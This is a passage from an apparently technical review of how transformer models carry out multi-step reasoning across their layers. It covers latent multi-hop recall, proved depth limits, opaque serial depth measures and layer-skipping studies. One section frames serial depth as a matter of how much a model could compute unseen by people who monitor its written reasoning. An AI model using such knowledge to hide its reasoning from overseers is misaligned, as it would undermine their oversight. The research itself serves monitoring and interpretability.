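### Recalling an answer without the chain

Liu and colleagues propose a recall-and-extract account of these results. In the lower layers, the model recalls many entities that could be relevant, including some from later hops. In the upper layers, attention selects the one that answers the question.

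They distinguish two kinds of recall. In vertical recall, the layers at one token retrieve facts one after another, as in a hop-aligned circuit. In horizontal recall, the preceding text makes an entity likely at a later token, even if the model hasn't computed the entities in between. For example, a question that mentions a novel, its author's country and a capital might make a particular city likely before the model has retrieved the author, so the answer appears early, as a kind of intuition.

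Liu and colleagues express this as a sum over different routes to the answer:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) · P(e₁ | e₀, r₁) · … · P(e_k | e_{k−1}, r_k) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other routes

P(chain) and P(direct) are the weights of the two main routes, and the product contains one lookup per hop. This could explain why inversions become more common in longer questions. If each lookup had an 80% chance of success, a two-hop chain would succeed 64% of the time and a four-hop chain 41%. Direct recall would then produce a larger share of the correct answers, unless it became less reliable at the same rate.

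The account also fits the earlier findings. Lindsey and colleagues found a chain and a direct route in the same model, and Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works because it strengthens weak recall in the lower layers. But a theory that includes both routes is consistent with either order, so the order alone is a weak test of it. A better test would be to check whether the early answer at the last token influences the final one.

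Liu and colleagues tried to find out with an intervention. They ran each question normally, then again with random noise added to the subject, and copied one state at a time from the noisy run into the normal one:

effect = P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, patched run)

In GPT-J, replacing lower-layer states at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing those at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing lower-layer states at the end of the question had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. Disturbing the attention output at the last token in the upper layers also lowered the probability of the correct answer, especially for longer questions, which fits the idea that attention extracts the answer there.

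These interventions don't match the readouts very well. In the table, the answer appears before the first bridge entity only in Llama 3 8B, where the lower-layer states at the last token matter little. GPT-J, where they matter more, keeps the expected order. The early answer in Llama 3 8B may therefore have little influence on the final answer. In GPT-J, the noise intervention shows that the lower-layer states carry useful information about the subject, but that information need not be the answer.

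### How firm is the inversion?

The inversion on four-hop questions is a difference of only 1.37 layers between two averages, which is small for this method. Biran and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B with the same Patchscopes prompt but different questions. Their mean layers for two hops were 8.9 and 13.5, compared with 4.6 and 10.1 in Liu and colleagues' study. Changing the questions thus moved both means by more than three layers.

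The comparison is also between layers at different token positions. Stepwise computation can span positions, but Liu and colleagues took Patchscopes readings only at the subject and the last token. If the model had formed the bridge entity at a token in between, at a lower layer than at the subject, these readings would not have shown it.

Both four-hop averages also fall in the lowest fifth of Llama 3 8B's layers, where random Patchscopes outputs can lower an earliest-layer average. Liu and colleagues' curves show that the answer becomes much more readable at the last token in deeper layers. The average of 4.24 therefore reflects the first isolated successes in decoding the answer, well before it is reliably readable.

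Liu and colleagues filtered the outputs to reduce noise. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained but shrank to 0.78 layers with the filter in the table, and to 0.17 layers (5.93 against 5.76) with one that removed the least similar 90% of outputs across the whole dataset. Under both filters, the answer still appeared more than a layer before the third bridge entity, on which it should depend directly. On three-hop questions, the answer came before the second bridge entity in the unfiltered data, but the filter in the table restored the full order, with the two bridge entities at layers 4.67 and 6.68 and the answer at 7.44.

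Inversions were also common in individual questions, so a few extreme cases did not produce the average. Among the Llama 3 8B questions where both entities could be read, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. The four-hop figure comes from 116 questions (95% confidence interval 61% to 77%).

This trend is the best evidence for the inversion, and a constant rate of false readings would not easily explain it. But the rate could rise with the number of hops if longer questions more often had common countries or cities as answers. One could check this by applying the readout to states from unrelated questions and counting how often it produces the same answer.

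The choice of questions may also contribute. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or the first relation. Liu and colleagues required the model to know every fact in the chain, but it could still have guessed the answer from the end of the question. Such guesses would make the answer readable early without needing a bridge entity. They may make up a larger share of the correct answers on four-hop questions, where working through the whole chain is harder.

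Larger models can show the predicted order even within one position. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 chains of equations to solve directly. At the token where the model answers, they found the earlier values at lower layers than the answer. But the equations contain everything the model needs, so this doesn't show what happens when it has to recall four facts.

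Even if the inversion is real, the model may still get its final answer from the chain, and the early answer may be only a first guess. Applying the swap that Lindsey and colleagues made in the Dallas question to four-hop questions could settle this. If changing the second or third bridge entity in Llama 3 8B changed the answer to match, the model would be using the chain. If the answer usually stayed the same wherever the entity was changed, direct recall would be the better explanation.

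## How many steps fit into a model's layers?

A model that answers a four-hop question by looking up each fact in turn needs enough layers for all four lookups, because each lookup has to finish at a lower layer than the next. The serial depth of a computation is the number of operations that must run one after another because each needs the previous result. A model's fixed number of layers limits this depth.

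A rough formula shows what the limit depends on. Suppose a model has L layers, needs the first s of them to read the question and the last o to turn the result into output, and takes c layers per step. The number of steps k that fit is then

k ≤ (L − s − o) / c

If a hypothetical model has 32 layers, with s = 15, o = 3 and c = 4, three steps fit but a fourth does not. Yu's Mistral model may have hit a similar limit, since it seemed to run out of layers on five-step problems. A longer prompt adds positions that can compute in parallel, but it doesn't raise the limit, because every path through the grid of positions and layers still passes through at most L layers.

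### A proved minimum

Yao and colleagues, whose 12-layer model looked up four entities in successive layers, also proved a minimum number of layers for questions with k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits in each number the model stores, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The theorem assumes that where each token attends does not depend on the entity named in the question, although it may depend on the relations. The number of hops can be at most the number of entities minus two. The bound also holds only for some sets of relations. For example, if every relation led from a person back to the same person, the model could copy the name.

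The proof counts how much information has to pass from one part of the question to another. In "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so the states at the relations can't contain anything about Jennifer. If Alice knows the relations and Bob knows only the name, Bob can work out the answer once Alice sends him everything that the attention heads carry from her part of the text to the last four tokens, which start with the name. Because the heads attend to the same places whatever the name is, Alice can prepare these vectors without knowing the name. There are 4LH vectors, each with d numbers of p bits, so her message has 4LpdH bits.

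The same message has to work for any name Bob might hold, so it must identify the whole function from starting person to answer. A message of this length can distinguish at most 2^(4LpdH) functions. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose chains produce many functions. The first moves everyone in a circle one place along and leaves a single outsider where they are. The second sends one member of the circle to the outsider and changes nothing else. At least 1.5^k chains of length k never use the second relation twice in a row, and these chains all give different functions. Alice's message therefore needs at least k · log₂ 1.5 bits, which is more than k/2. Rearranging 4LpdH ≥ k/2 gives the bound.

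GPT-2 small, the design that Yao and colleagues trained, has a width of 768 and 12 heads. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12 = 1,179,648, so the theorem requires one layer for roughly every 1.2 million hops, or 0.0000034 layers for four hops. Their larger dataset has 500 entities, which limits k to 498, so the bound stays far below one layer. This calculation also overstates the model's capacity, because each head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, not 768. Correcting for this gives one layer per 98,000 hops, which is still far more hops than the dataset allows. The theorem shows that depth must eventually grow with the number of hops if nothing else about the model changes, but it can't explain why a model with 12 layers looks up four entities in order.

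Another argument doesn't need the assumption about attention, but it relies on an unproved conjecture. In this argument, there are five entities and each relation shuffles them. Most complexity theorists believe that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can't compute the result of arbitrarily long chains of shuffles. Such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, so if the conjecture is true, every fixed number of layers fails at some chain length. As Yao and colleagues point out, however, this doesn't show how fast the number of layers has to grow with the length of the chain.

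Their experiments suggest a much tighter limit than either argument. They trained shallow models on the smaller version of their task, with as many questions as the 12-layer model had needed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 2%:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
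| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

These models needed about one layer per hop, and sometimes one more. The 2-layer model did better on four hops than on three, perhaps because there were four times as many training questions for four hops. The table shows only what the models learned, and a shallow model might have been able to represent a solution it did not find in training.

### Combining steps in pairs

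A chain of dependent steps doesn't have to run one step at a time. Suppose a problem applies eight functions to a starting value x, beginning with f₁. The stepwise method computes f₁(x), then f₂(f₁(x)), and so on, which takes eight operations in a row. A model could also combine the functions with each other before it applies them to x. If f₂∘f₁ means "first f₁, then f₂", three rounds are enough:

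| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 | f₂∘f₁, f₄∘f₃, f₆∘f₅, f₈∘f₇ |
| 2 | f₄∘f₃∘f₂∘f₁, f₈∘f₇∘f₆∘f₅ |
| 3 | f₈∘f₇∘f₆∘f₅∘f₄∘f₃∘f₂∘f₁ |

The combinations within a round don't depend on each other, so the model can compute them in parallel. Combining k functions takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up, so a thousand functions need only ten. The model then applies the final function to x.

With this method, the model's intermediate results are functions such as "subtract 3", which appear in order from layer to layer. The running values f₁(x), f₂(f₁(x)) and so on never exist, so probes for them should find nothing before the answer appears, even though the model has calculated it in several dependent steps. Few experiments look for the functions.

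How practical this is depends on how compactly the model can describe a combined function. In arithmetic it is easy, since "subtract 5" followed by "add 2" is "subtract 3". The trick also works for lines like B = 7 − C, which defeated the models that Lin and colleagues tested. Any line that multiplies the previous value by a number a and adds a number b can be combined with the next such line into a third of the same form:

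a₂(a₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)x + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

Two numbers are therefore enough to describe a chain of any length.

Facts about people are harder to compress. In the larger dataset of Yao and colleagues, a relation is a table with one entry for each of the 100 people in a level, so the 20 relations together hold 2,000 facts per level. A model that combined two relations in advance would need a table for each of the 400 possible pairs, or 40,000 entries. Looking up one person at a time requires far fewer entries, which may be why their model did so. When they replaced states at the relation words, the effects suggested that information about the fourth relation starts to reach the last token only at about layer 4, when the model needs it.

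Sums can take even less depth. The output of an attention head is a weighted sum of vectors from other positions:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

If a head gives eight numbers equal weights αⱼ, it adds them all in one layer, without a running total. The model still needs further layers to turn this raw quantity into the right digits. Mamidanna and colleagues found that in three-number sums, the last token collects all the numbers within two layers, which is compatible with this kind of method.

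*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves how much depth transformers need for two problems. The first is recognising regular languages, which amounts to tracking a state that changes with each input symbol, like the position of a ball under shuffled cups. The second is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a chain of links joins two points. Transformers can solve both if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough. Logarithmic growth is plausible because the work can be combined in pairs. Each symbol acts as a function on the state, so neighbouring functions can be composed, and short chains of links can be joined into chains twice as long. In experiments on regular languages, the depth that transformers needed to learn the task closely matched the theory.

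Doubling the length of such a problem therefore requires only a fixed number of extra layers. If each round took two layers, 20 layers would in principle be enough for 1,024 steps. A model that solves a problem with more steps than it has layers can't be computing every running value in a separate layer, but it may still be doing the whole calculation.

### Depth in school maths

In July 2024, an earlier instalment of *Physics of Language Models* found that depth can matter more than size. Models similar to GPT-2 were trained from scratch on invented school-maths problems, such as finding how many backpacks a school has. The quantities depended on one another, the sentences came in random order, and all arithmetic was modulo 23. A 16-layer model with a width of 576 solved problems with more operations than a 4-layer model with a width of 1,920 could, although the 4-layer model was twice as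 large.

Deep models had an advantage even though these models wrote out their solutions, and the study attributes this to the complexity of the computation they left unwritten. The solutions in the training data contained only the quantities needed for the answer, and the models learned to leave out the rest. To choose its first line, a model must therefore already have determined which quantities it will need, by working backwards from the question. If the question asks for c, which depends on b, which depends on a, the model can identify a as necessary only by way of b. Quantities further from the question take more of these unwritten steps to reach, so they should require more layers.

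Probes showed that the models do this planning before they write anything. At the end of the question, a probe classified quantities as needed or not needed with 99.8% accuracy in problems with 15 operations, the most in that model's training data, and 94.7% in problems with 23. When a model put an unnecessary quantity into an otherwise correct solution, the probe had wrongly classified that quantity as needed in 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the test. The probes read only the last layer, so these figures do not show how the plan develops across layers. The probing method also adjusted the model's input slightly, but it worked less well on an untrained network, so most of the information probably came from the trained model.

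### How many steps models manage

Models complete far fewer steps than pairwise combination would allow. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many they manage using star graphs, in which several branches of equal length start from one central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the links and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. The branches all look alike from the centre, so the model can't tell which one to choose without following the links. The obvious method is to trace the branch back from its end, which takes one step per link.

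Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single branch length and gave it feedback only on its answer. They could not train GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, this way, so they put three solved examples in its prompt and switched off its reasoning.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
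| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 |

The last column gives the greatest length at which a model did better than guessing, and this is a lenient standard. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches b, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/b) / (1 − 1/b)

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passed a given length if its skill was clearly above zero for at least one number of branches. GPT-5.4's skill averaged 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, so it was making many mistakes before its limit of seven steps.

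The number of layers does not explain the small transformer's limit. Versions with 16 and 32 layers also solved three steps and failed at four, and adding attention heads or width did not help. The models seem to have trouble discovering the method. When a model receives feedback only on its final answer, a method that gets three of four steps right scores no better than a guess. Language models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on graphs with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve some graphs with up to eight.

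Adding easier problems to the training data helps a great deal. Xu and colleagues cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), whose small transformers learned at least 15 steps when trained on a mix of short and long searches. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that models can learn to solve at least five times more steps than Xu and colleagues had measured, so the earlier ceiling was not the limit set by depth. Xu and colleagues' GPT-4o result may also be too low, since they trained that model on only 100 examples per type of graph.

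On the graphs with four or five branches that the small transformer had learned to solve, attention from the last token went to the end of the branch in the lower layers, then moved back link by link towards the centre in higher layers. There was no such pattern on graphs with two branches, where the model may have followed one branch from the centre and chosen the other if the first led to the wrong end. Attention patterns don't prove that the model used what it attended to, but the contrast suggests that the same network can learn a stepwise search for one version of a task and a different method for another.

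A model may also need fewer serial operations than the task has steps. It could join neighbouring links into pieces of two, then four, then eight, covering eight links in three rounds. A score of seven steps therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 performs seven operations in a row.

Models manage fewer steps when they have to recall the facts. A three-hop question might ask for the motto of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the atomic number of a given element. When they had to answer such questions directly, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4, from earlier that year, got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, these models did little or no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning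 inflated its scores.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 also scored higher with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's scores dropped to 46% and 18%. Filler gives a model more positions but no more layers, so a shortage of layers can't have been the only reason for Gemini 3 Pro's failures. When the prompt supplied the facts in tables and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of those with four hops. It evidently has enough layers for four table lookups. Recalling a fact may take more layers than finding it in the prompt, or the model may store some facts in layers too early for it to use them late in a chain.

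### Serial depth beyond the layer count

People who oversee AI models by reading their written reasoning want to know how much a model could work out without writing it down. The number of layers is a rough guide, but the definition of a layer is not obvious, and one layer can do much more than another. Two studies from 2026 therefore propose finer measures of opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between consecutive readable results, such as written tokens.

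Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break a network down into simple operations with at most two inputs. They then look for the longest path from an input to an output. Multiplying a list of numbers by weights counts as one level, because all the multiplications can happen at once. Adding up n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up, because the additions can happen in pairs. For a model with L layers and width D that reads T tokens, the total grows in proportion to

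L × (log T + log D)

The expression is proportional to the number of layers but grows only logarithmically with width and text length. For Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths from 4,490 for the smallest version to 11,662 for the largest. The smallest version's depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the text length, so doubling the text length adds only 8.

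These figures are upper limits, because there might be a way to arrange the same computation with less serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have less serial depth than ordinary models. Their calculator gave 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. But the first figure is for a text of 512 tokens and the second is for a text of the maximum length, and the two designs also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general.

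Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set stricter rules for what counts as a readable result. The model must have learned the meaning of its tokens from human-readable material such as text, code or images, and later training must not turn them into a code for something else. Written reasoning still counts as readable if it becomes garbled during ordinary training, so the measure can be calculated before training starts but does not guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. Their operations can be any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with width d and text length S, this gives approximately

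depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, a width of 768 and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. Doubling the width would raise this to 852, and doubling the number of layers would raise it to 1,608.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Sheffield and colleagues calculate 1,954, less than half of that, mainly because they allow more powerful operations and pack them more tightly. Because the two measures differ this much, depths are comparable only within one measure.

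Neither number measures how many steps of a problem a model can solve. In Sheffield and colleagues' calculation, a typical layer of the small Gemma model contributes 73 levels, 45 from attention and 28 from the MLP, and most of these add up the terms of large multiplications. But the count does confirm that a layer can be divided into smaller steps, which is why two dependent values can become readable at the same layer.

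Sheffield and colleagues find that their measure of depth closely tracks the number of layers across open models, with two notable exceptions. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer because it passes information along the text in a partly recurrent way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalising calculation 100 times, twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 levels. Each repetition handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can hardly contribute to reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high score as a flaw in their measure.

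Serial depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If companies keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and keep dividing it between model size and data as they have in the past, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 on their measure. OpenAI doesn't publish the design of its models, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its frontier models' computation graphs, including that of GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Running the same layers several times in one forward pass could increase depth much faster.

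## Do problems with more steps use later layers?

The limit on steps suggests another test, which doesn't require reading any intermediate value. If each step takes some layers and has to wait for the previous one, the model should finish problems with more steps at later layers. In the hypothetical model from the previous section, which starts calculating after layer 15 and takes four layers per step, one step would finish at layer 19 and three steps at layer 27. Relying on more layers for harder problems is called adaptive depth use.

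In 2025, Csordás and colleagues found no sign of adaptive depth use in general-purpose models, but Curth and colleagues found some in April 2026. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B and came to different conclusions about it, so the tasks and measurements must account for some of the disagreement.

The prediction assumes that the model starts at the same layer however long the problem is, and that it does one step at a time. If it combined steps in pairs instead, the number of layers it needs would grow much more slowly with the number of steps.

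### What the upper half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten GSM8K problems. They first compared each layer's update with the residual stream it is added to. Around the middle of the network, the updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream. In much of the first half, the updates partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while in the second half they mostly strengthened it.

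They then skipped one layer at a time, passing the state on unchanged, and measured how this affected the later layers. If u is a later layer's normal update and ũ is its update after the skip, the effect is

effect = ‖u − ũ‖ / ‖u‖

Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer and recorded the largest effect across all tokens and prompts, because a model may need some layers only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, although it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect only on later tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no influence.

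Csordás and colleagues report that the second half of the layers contributes less than the first half in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. They conclude that the upper layers mainly refine the probabilities of the next token and don't produce results for further computation. The largest Qwen 3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, was a partial exception. Its lower layers seemed to work independently of each other, and it started to combine information across tokens only at about layer 40 of 64.

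If a model computes new results only in its lower half, it has room for fewer steps, but those steps could still run in order. The upper half probably computes new results as well. In Mamidanna and colleagues' sums, the last token received the numbers only around the middle of the network, so the addition must have happened there or above. A small update can also be important, since replacing a 12 with a 13 might change only a small part of a state.

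### The depth score

To test whether harder problems shift the work upwards, Csordás and colleagues summarised the skipping results in a single number. If e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on the layers above it, at later tokens, the depth score is

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

This score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, so it rises when the later layers matter more. Csordás and colleagues calculated it for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 20 questions at each hop count in MQuAKE. In Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models, the score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

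An average over all layers changes little when a few layers become more important. In a hypothetical 80-layer model whose layers all matter equally, the score is 40.5. If a harder problem makes layers 51 to 55 twice as important, the score rises only to 41.2. With 20 problems per level, random differences between problems could hide a shift of that size.

The score also leaves out some of the computation that matters most for a direct answer, because it counts only a layer's effect on later tokens. The last steps before a one-token answer may happen at the token that produces the answer. A chain of lookups that stays at this token, like the one in Yao and colleagues' GPT-2 models, would barely affect the score.

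The score can detect larger differences, though. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with a method that starts with a shallow model and repeatedly inserts new layers in the middle. Models with 1.7 billion parameters grown this way had higher depth scores on both MATH and MQuAKE than an ordinary model of the same size. They also solved up to 18.6% of maths word problems, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model. How much a model uses its later layers therefore depends partly on its training.

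The flat scores don't justify Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that the models don't split problems into parts and combine the results. A model could always do the first lookup in layers 5 to 10 and the second in layers 11 to 20, however hard the question is. It would then work through the steps in a fixed order without using more layers for harder questions. On questions that need more lookups, it might fail or find the answer in another way. The latter is plausible for MQuAKE, where Liu and colleagues could often read the answers to four-hop questions in surprisingly early layers.

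### How long each token matters

Csordás and colleagues also looked for the order of steps within individual problems, using a method they call residual erasure. They replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state from GSM8K problems, which contains no information about the specific problem. They measured the largest change this caused in the model's probabilities for the answer tokens. If erasing a number at layer 20 makes no difference, the layers above no longer need information from that token.

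If a model adds 5 + 7 + 3 from left to right, it doesn't need the 3 until it has computed 12, so the token "3" should matter until a later layer than "5" and "7". In the arithmetic example that Csordás and colleagues show for Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and none mattered much after that. The result was less clear for a two-hop question, but the second half of the network again had little effect.

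This is good evidence that the model doesn't fetch the numbers one at a time, but it may still add them one at a time after they reach the last token. Erasing the original tokens at that stage would have no effect, because the last token already has copies of the numbers. Residual erasure therefore shows when a number is transferred, but it can miss the calculation that follows.

The result was different for small models, with 244 million parameters, that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic. In the examples they studied, later steps of a calculation used later layers, as expected if the models compute step by step. The effect was stronger in models trained to predict only the answers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting the questions, which are mostly random numbers, takes up capacity that a model could otherwise use for calculating. Standard transformers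 trained to predict only the answers also solved 48% of a set of longer multiplication and division problems, compared with 41% for those trained to predict the questions as well.

The researchers had only four examples, which they inspected by hand, and every model got one of them wrong. But the result agrees with the diagonal pattern that Lin and colleagues found in their small arithmetic models. The transformer design evidently allows later steps to happen in later layers, so the flat results for large models are probably due more to their training or to how researchers measured them.

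### Averages over written answers

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work of Csordás and colleagues to more models and a wider range of difficulty. They tested twelve models based on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday text, and AIME24 contains problems from a difficult competition.

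They defined a model's effective depth in three ways. One is the layer at which the updates switch from cancelling to strengthening the residual stream. The other two use the logit lens. They mark the layer at which the gap between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum, and the layer at which the five top candidates overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. These are the results for three of the models on two of the measures:

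| Model | Layers | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Updates start to strengthen | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Top candidates overlap | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Updates start to strengthen | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Top candidates overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | Updates start to strengthen | 43 | 46 | 46 |
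| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | Top candidates overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't adapt their use of depth to a problem's difficulty. They also found no consistent increase in depth use in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Their results do show a small difference between maths and everyday text. The switch to strengthening came one to four layers later on AIME24 (maths) than on HellaSwag (everyday text) in seven of the twelve models, and at the same layer in the other five. But between the two maths benchmarks, it came later in three models and earlier in four. The small difference therefore looks more like an effect of the type of text than of difficulty.

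The two logit lens measures are unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the effective depth measured by the prediction gap was layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

A more basic problem is that a hard competition problem doesn't have to be hard at each token, because the model can write down each result before it starts the next step. An AIME solution is longer than a GSM8K solution, but each token may need about the same number of layers. Averages over written answers are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle ten steps without writing them down.

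They also mix very different tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens on two 32-layer models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Words like "the" first became the top candidate at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact that was three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Part of the gap between word types arises because early layers often guess common words by default. In Pythia's first layer, the top candidate was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases.

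*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows similar differences within one answer by GPT-OSS-120B, a 36-layer open model. The model's predictions for routine words settled in fairly early layers, but its predictions for the results after plus and equals signs settled much later. After the answer "13" had appeared once, the model needed fewer layers to predict it again.

Suppose one token in twenty depends on a calculation the model doesn't write out, and these tokens settle five layers later on harder problems. The average settling layer over the whole answer then rises by only a quarter of a layer.

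Long texts can distort the results in the other direction. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) applied layer skipping to models that use tools over several turns, and found that the models relied on more layers, and deeper ones, in later turns. But the text grows with every turn, and the paper measures the largest effect at any token. With more tokens, that maximum tends to be higher even if the model treats each token the same way.

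### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues designed their family stories to avoid these problems. A program generated 100 stories without irrelevant facts for each length from 2 to 10 hops. In a two-hop story, for example, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Each answer is a single token, so the model has to produce it in one forward pass.

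The study covered five families of models (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama) with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, accuracy was low and the correct answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer for all story lengths. In some of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to appear several layers later for long stories than for short ones.

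One would expect this if each hop takes extra layers, but it isn't direct evidence that the model computes the steps in order, because Curth and colleagues tracked only the final answer and not the relations in between. Longer stories also contain more names and sentences, and a model may need more layers just to work out which facts belong together.

In the patching experiments, information about the relation that Curth and colleagues changed generally left that relation's token at a lower layer when the story was longer. In stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, it also reached the last token at a lower layer on average. The models therefore seem to spread the work over more layers by starting earlier rather than finishing later.

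Neither the prediction at the start of this section nor the depth score allows for longer problems starting at an earlier layer. If a longer problem starts earlier and ends at the same layer, the average depth of the computation falls. If it starts earlier and ends later, the average may not change. The depth score can therefore stay flat even when a model uses more layers for longer problems.

The number of hops is also an imperfect measure of the number of steps. In a story with only brothers and sisters, the answer is always "brother" or "sister" however long the chain is, so a model can skip most of it. Even in the more varied stories, the family tree has only three generations, which limits how complicated the relations can get. When Curth and colleagues repeated the patching on these varied stories, information again left the changed relation at an earlier layer in longer stories, but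 it no longer reached the last token earlier.

Curth and colleagues also applied some of the earlier measures to their own stories to see how much the choice of measure matters. In the general-purpose models, the size and direction of the updates differed only slightly between short and long stories, and the differences were not consistent across model families. Even with a controlled task, these measures show little of the variation that the logit lens and patching detect.

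### After training on the stories

The effects were clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They used either full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, or LoRA, which adds small corrections, in this case only to the attention weights. Both methods produced models that could solve new stories with up to 10 hops.

After full fine-tuning, the logit lens showed the correct answer at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. After LoRA, the answer appeared at about the same depth for all lengths. Patching showed some adaptation in both cases. When the chain was longer, the models began combining information earlier and finished later.

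The fully fine-tuned models also gave the best evidence about order. Information about the last relation in a story reached the final token first, and information about the first relation reached it last. This order would fit a model that combines the first relation with the second at the second relation's token, then adds the third at the next one, because information about the first relation would go through the most steps. Patching supports this explanation, because much of the information passed through the tokens of the relations in between.

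Using more of their layers didn't make these models better at longer problems. On stories with 11 to 15 hops, the fully fine-tuned models did worse than on shorter ones, while the LoRA models kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had learned to use all their layers for the story lengths in their training data and had none left for more hops. But full fine-tuning destroyed the models' ability to predict ordinary text, so they may instead have adapted too closely to their training stories.

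Csordás and colleagues had seen much less change when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. Their overall measure suggested deeper computation, but in individual problems the effect was limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. Curth and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain part of the difference because it allows larger changes to the weights at each training step.

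## Does the order appear when layers are run repeatedly?

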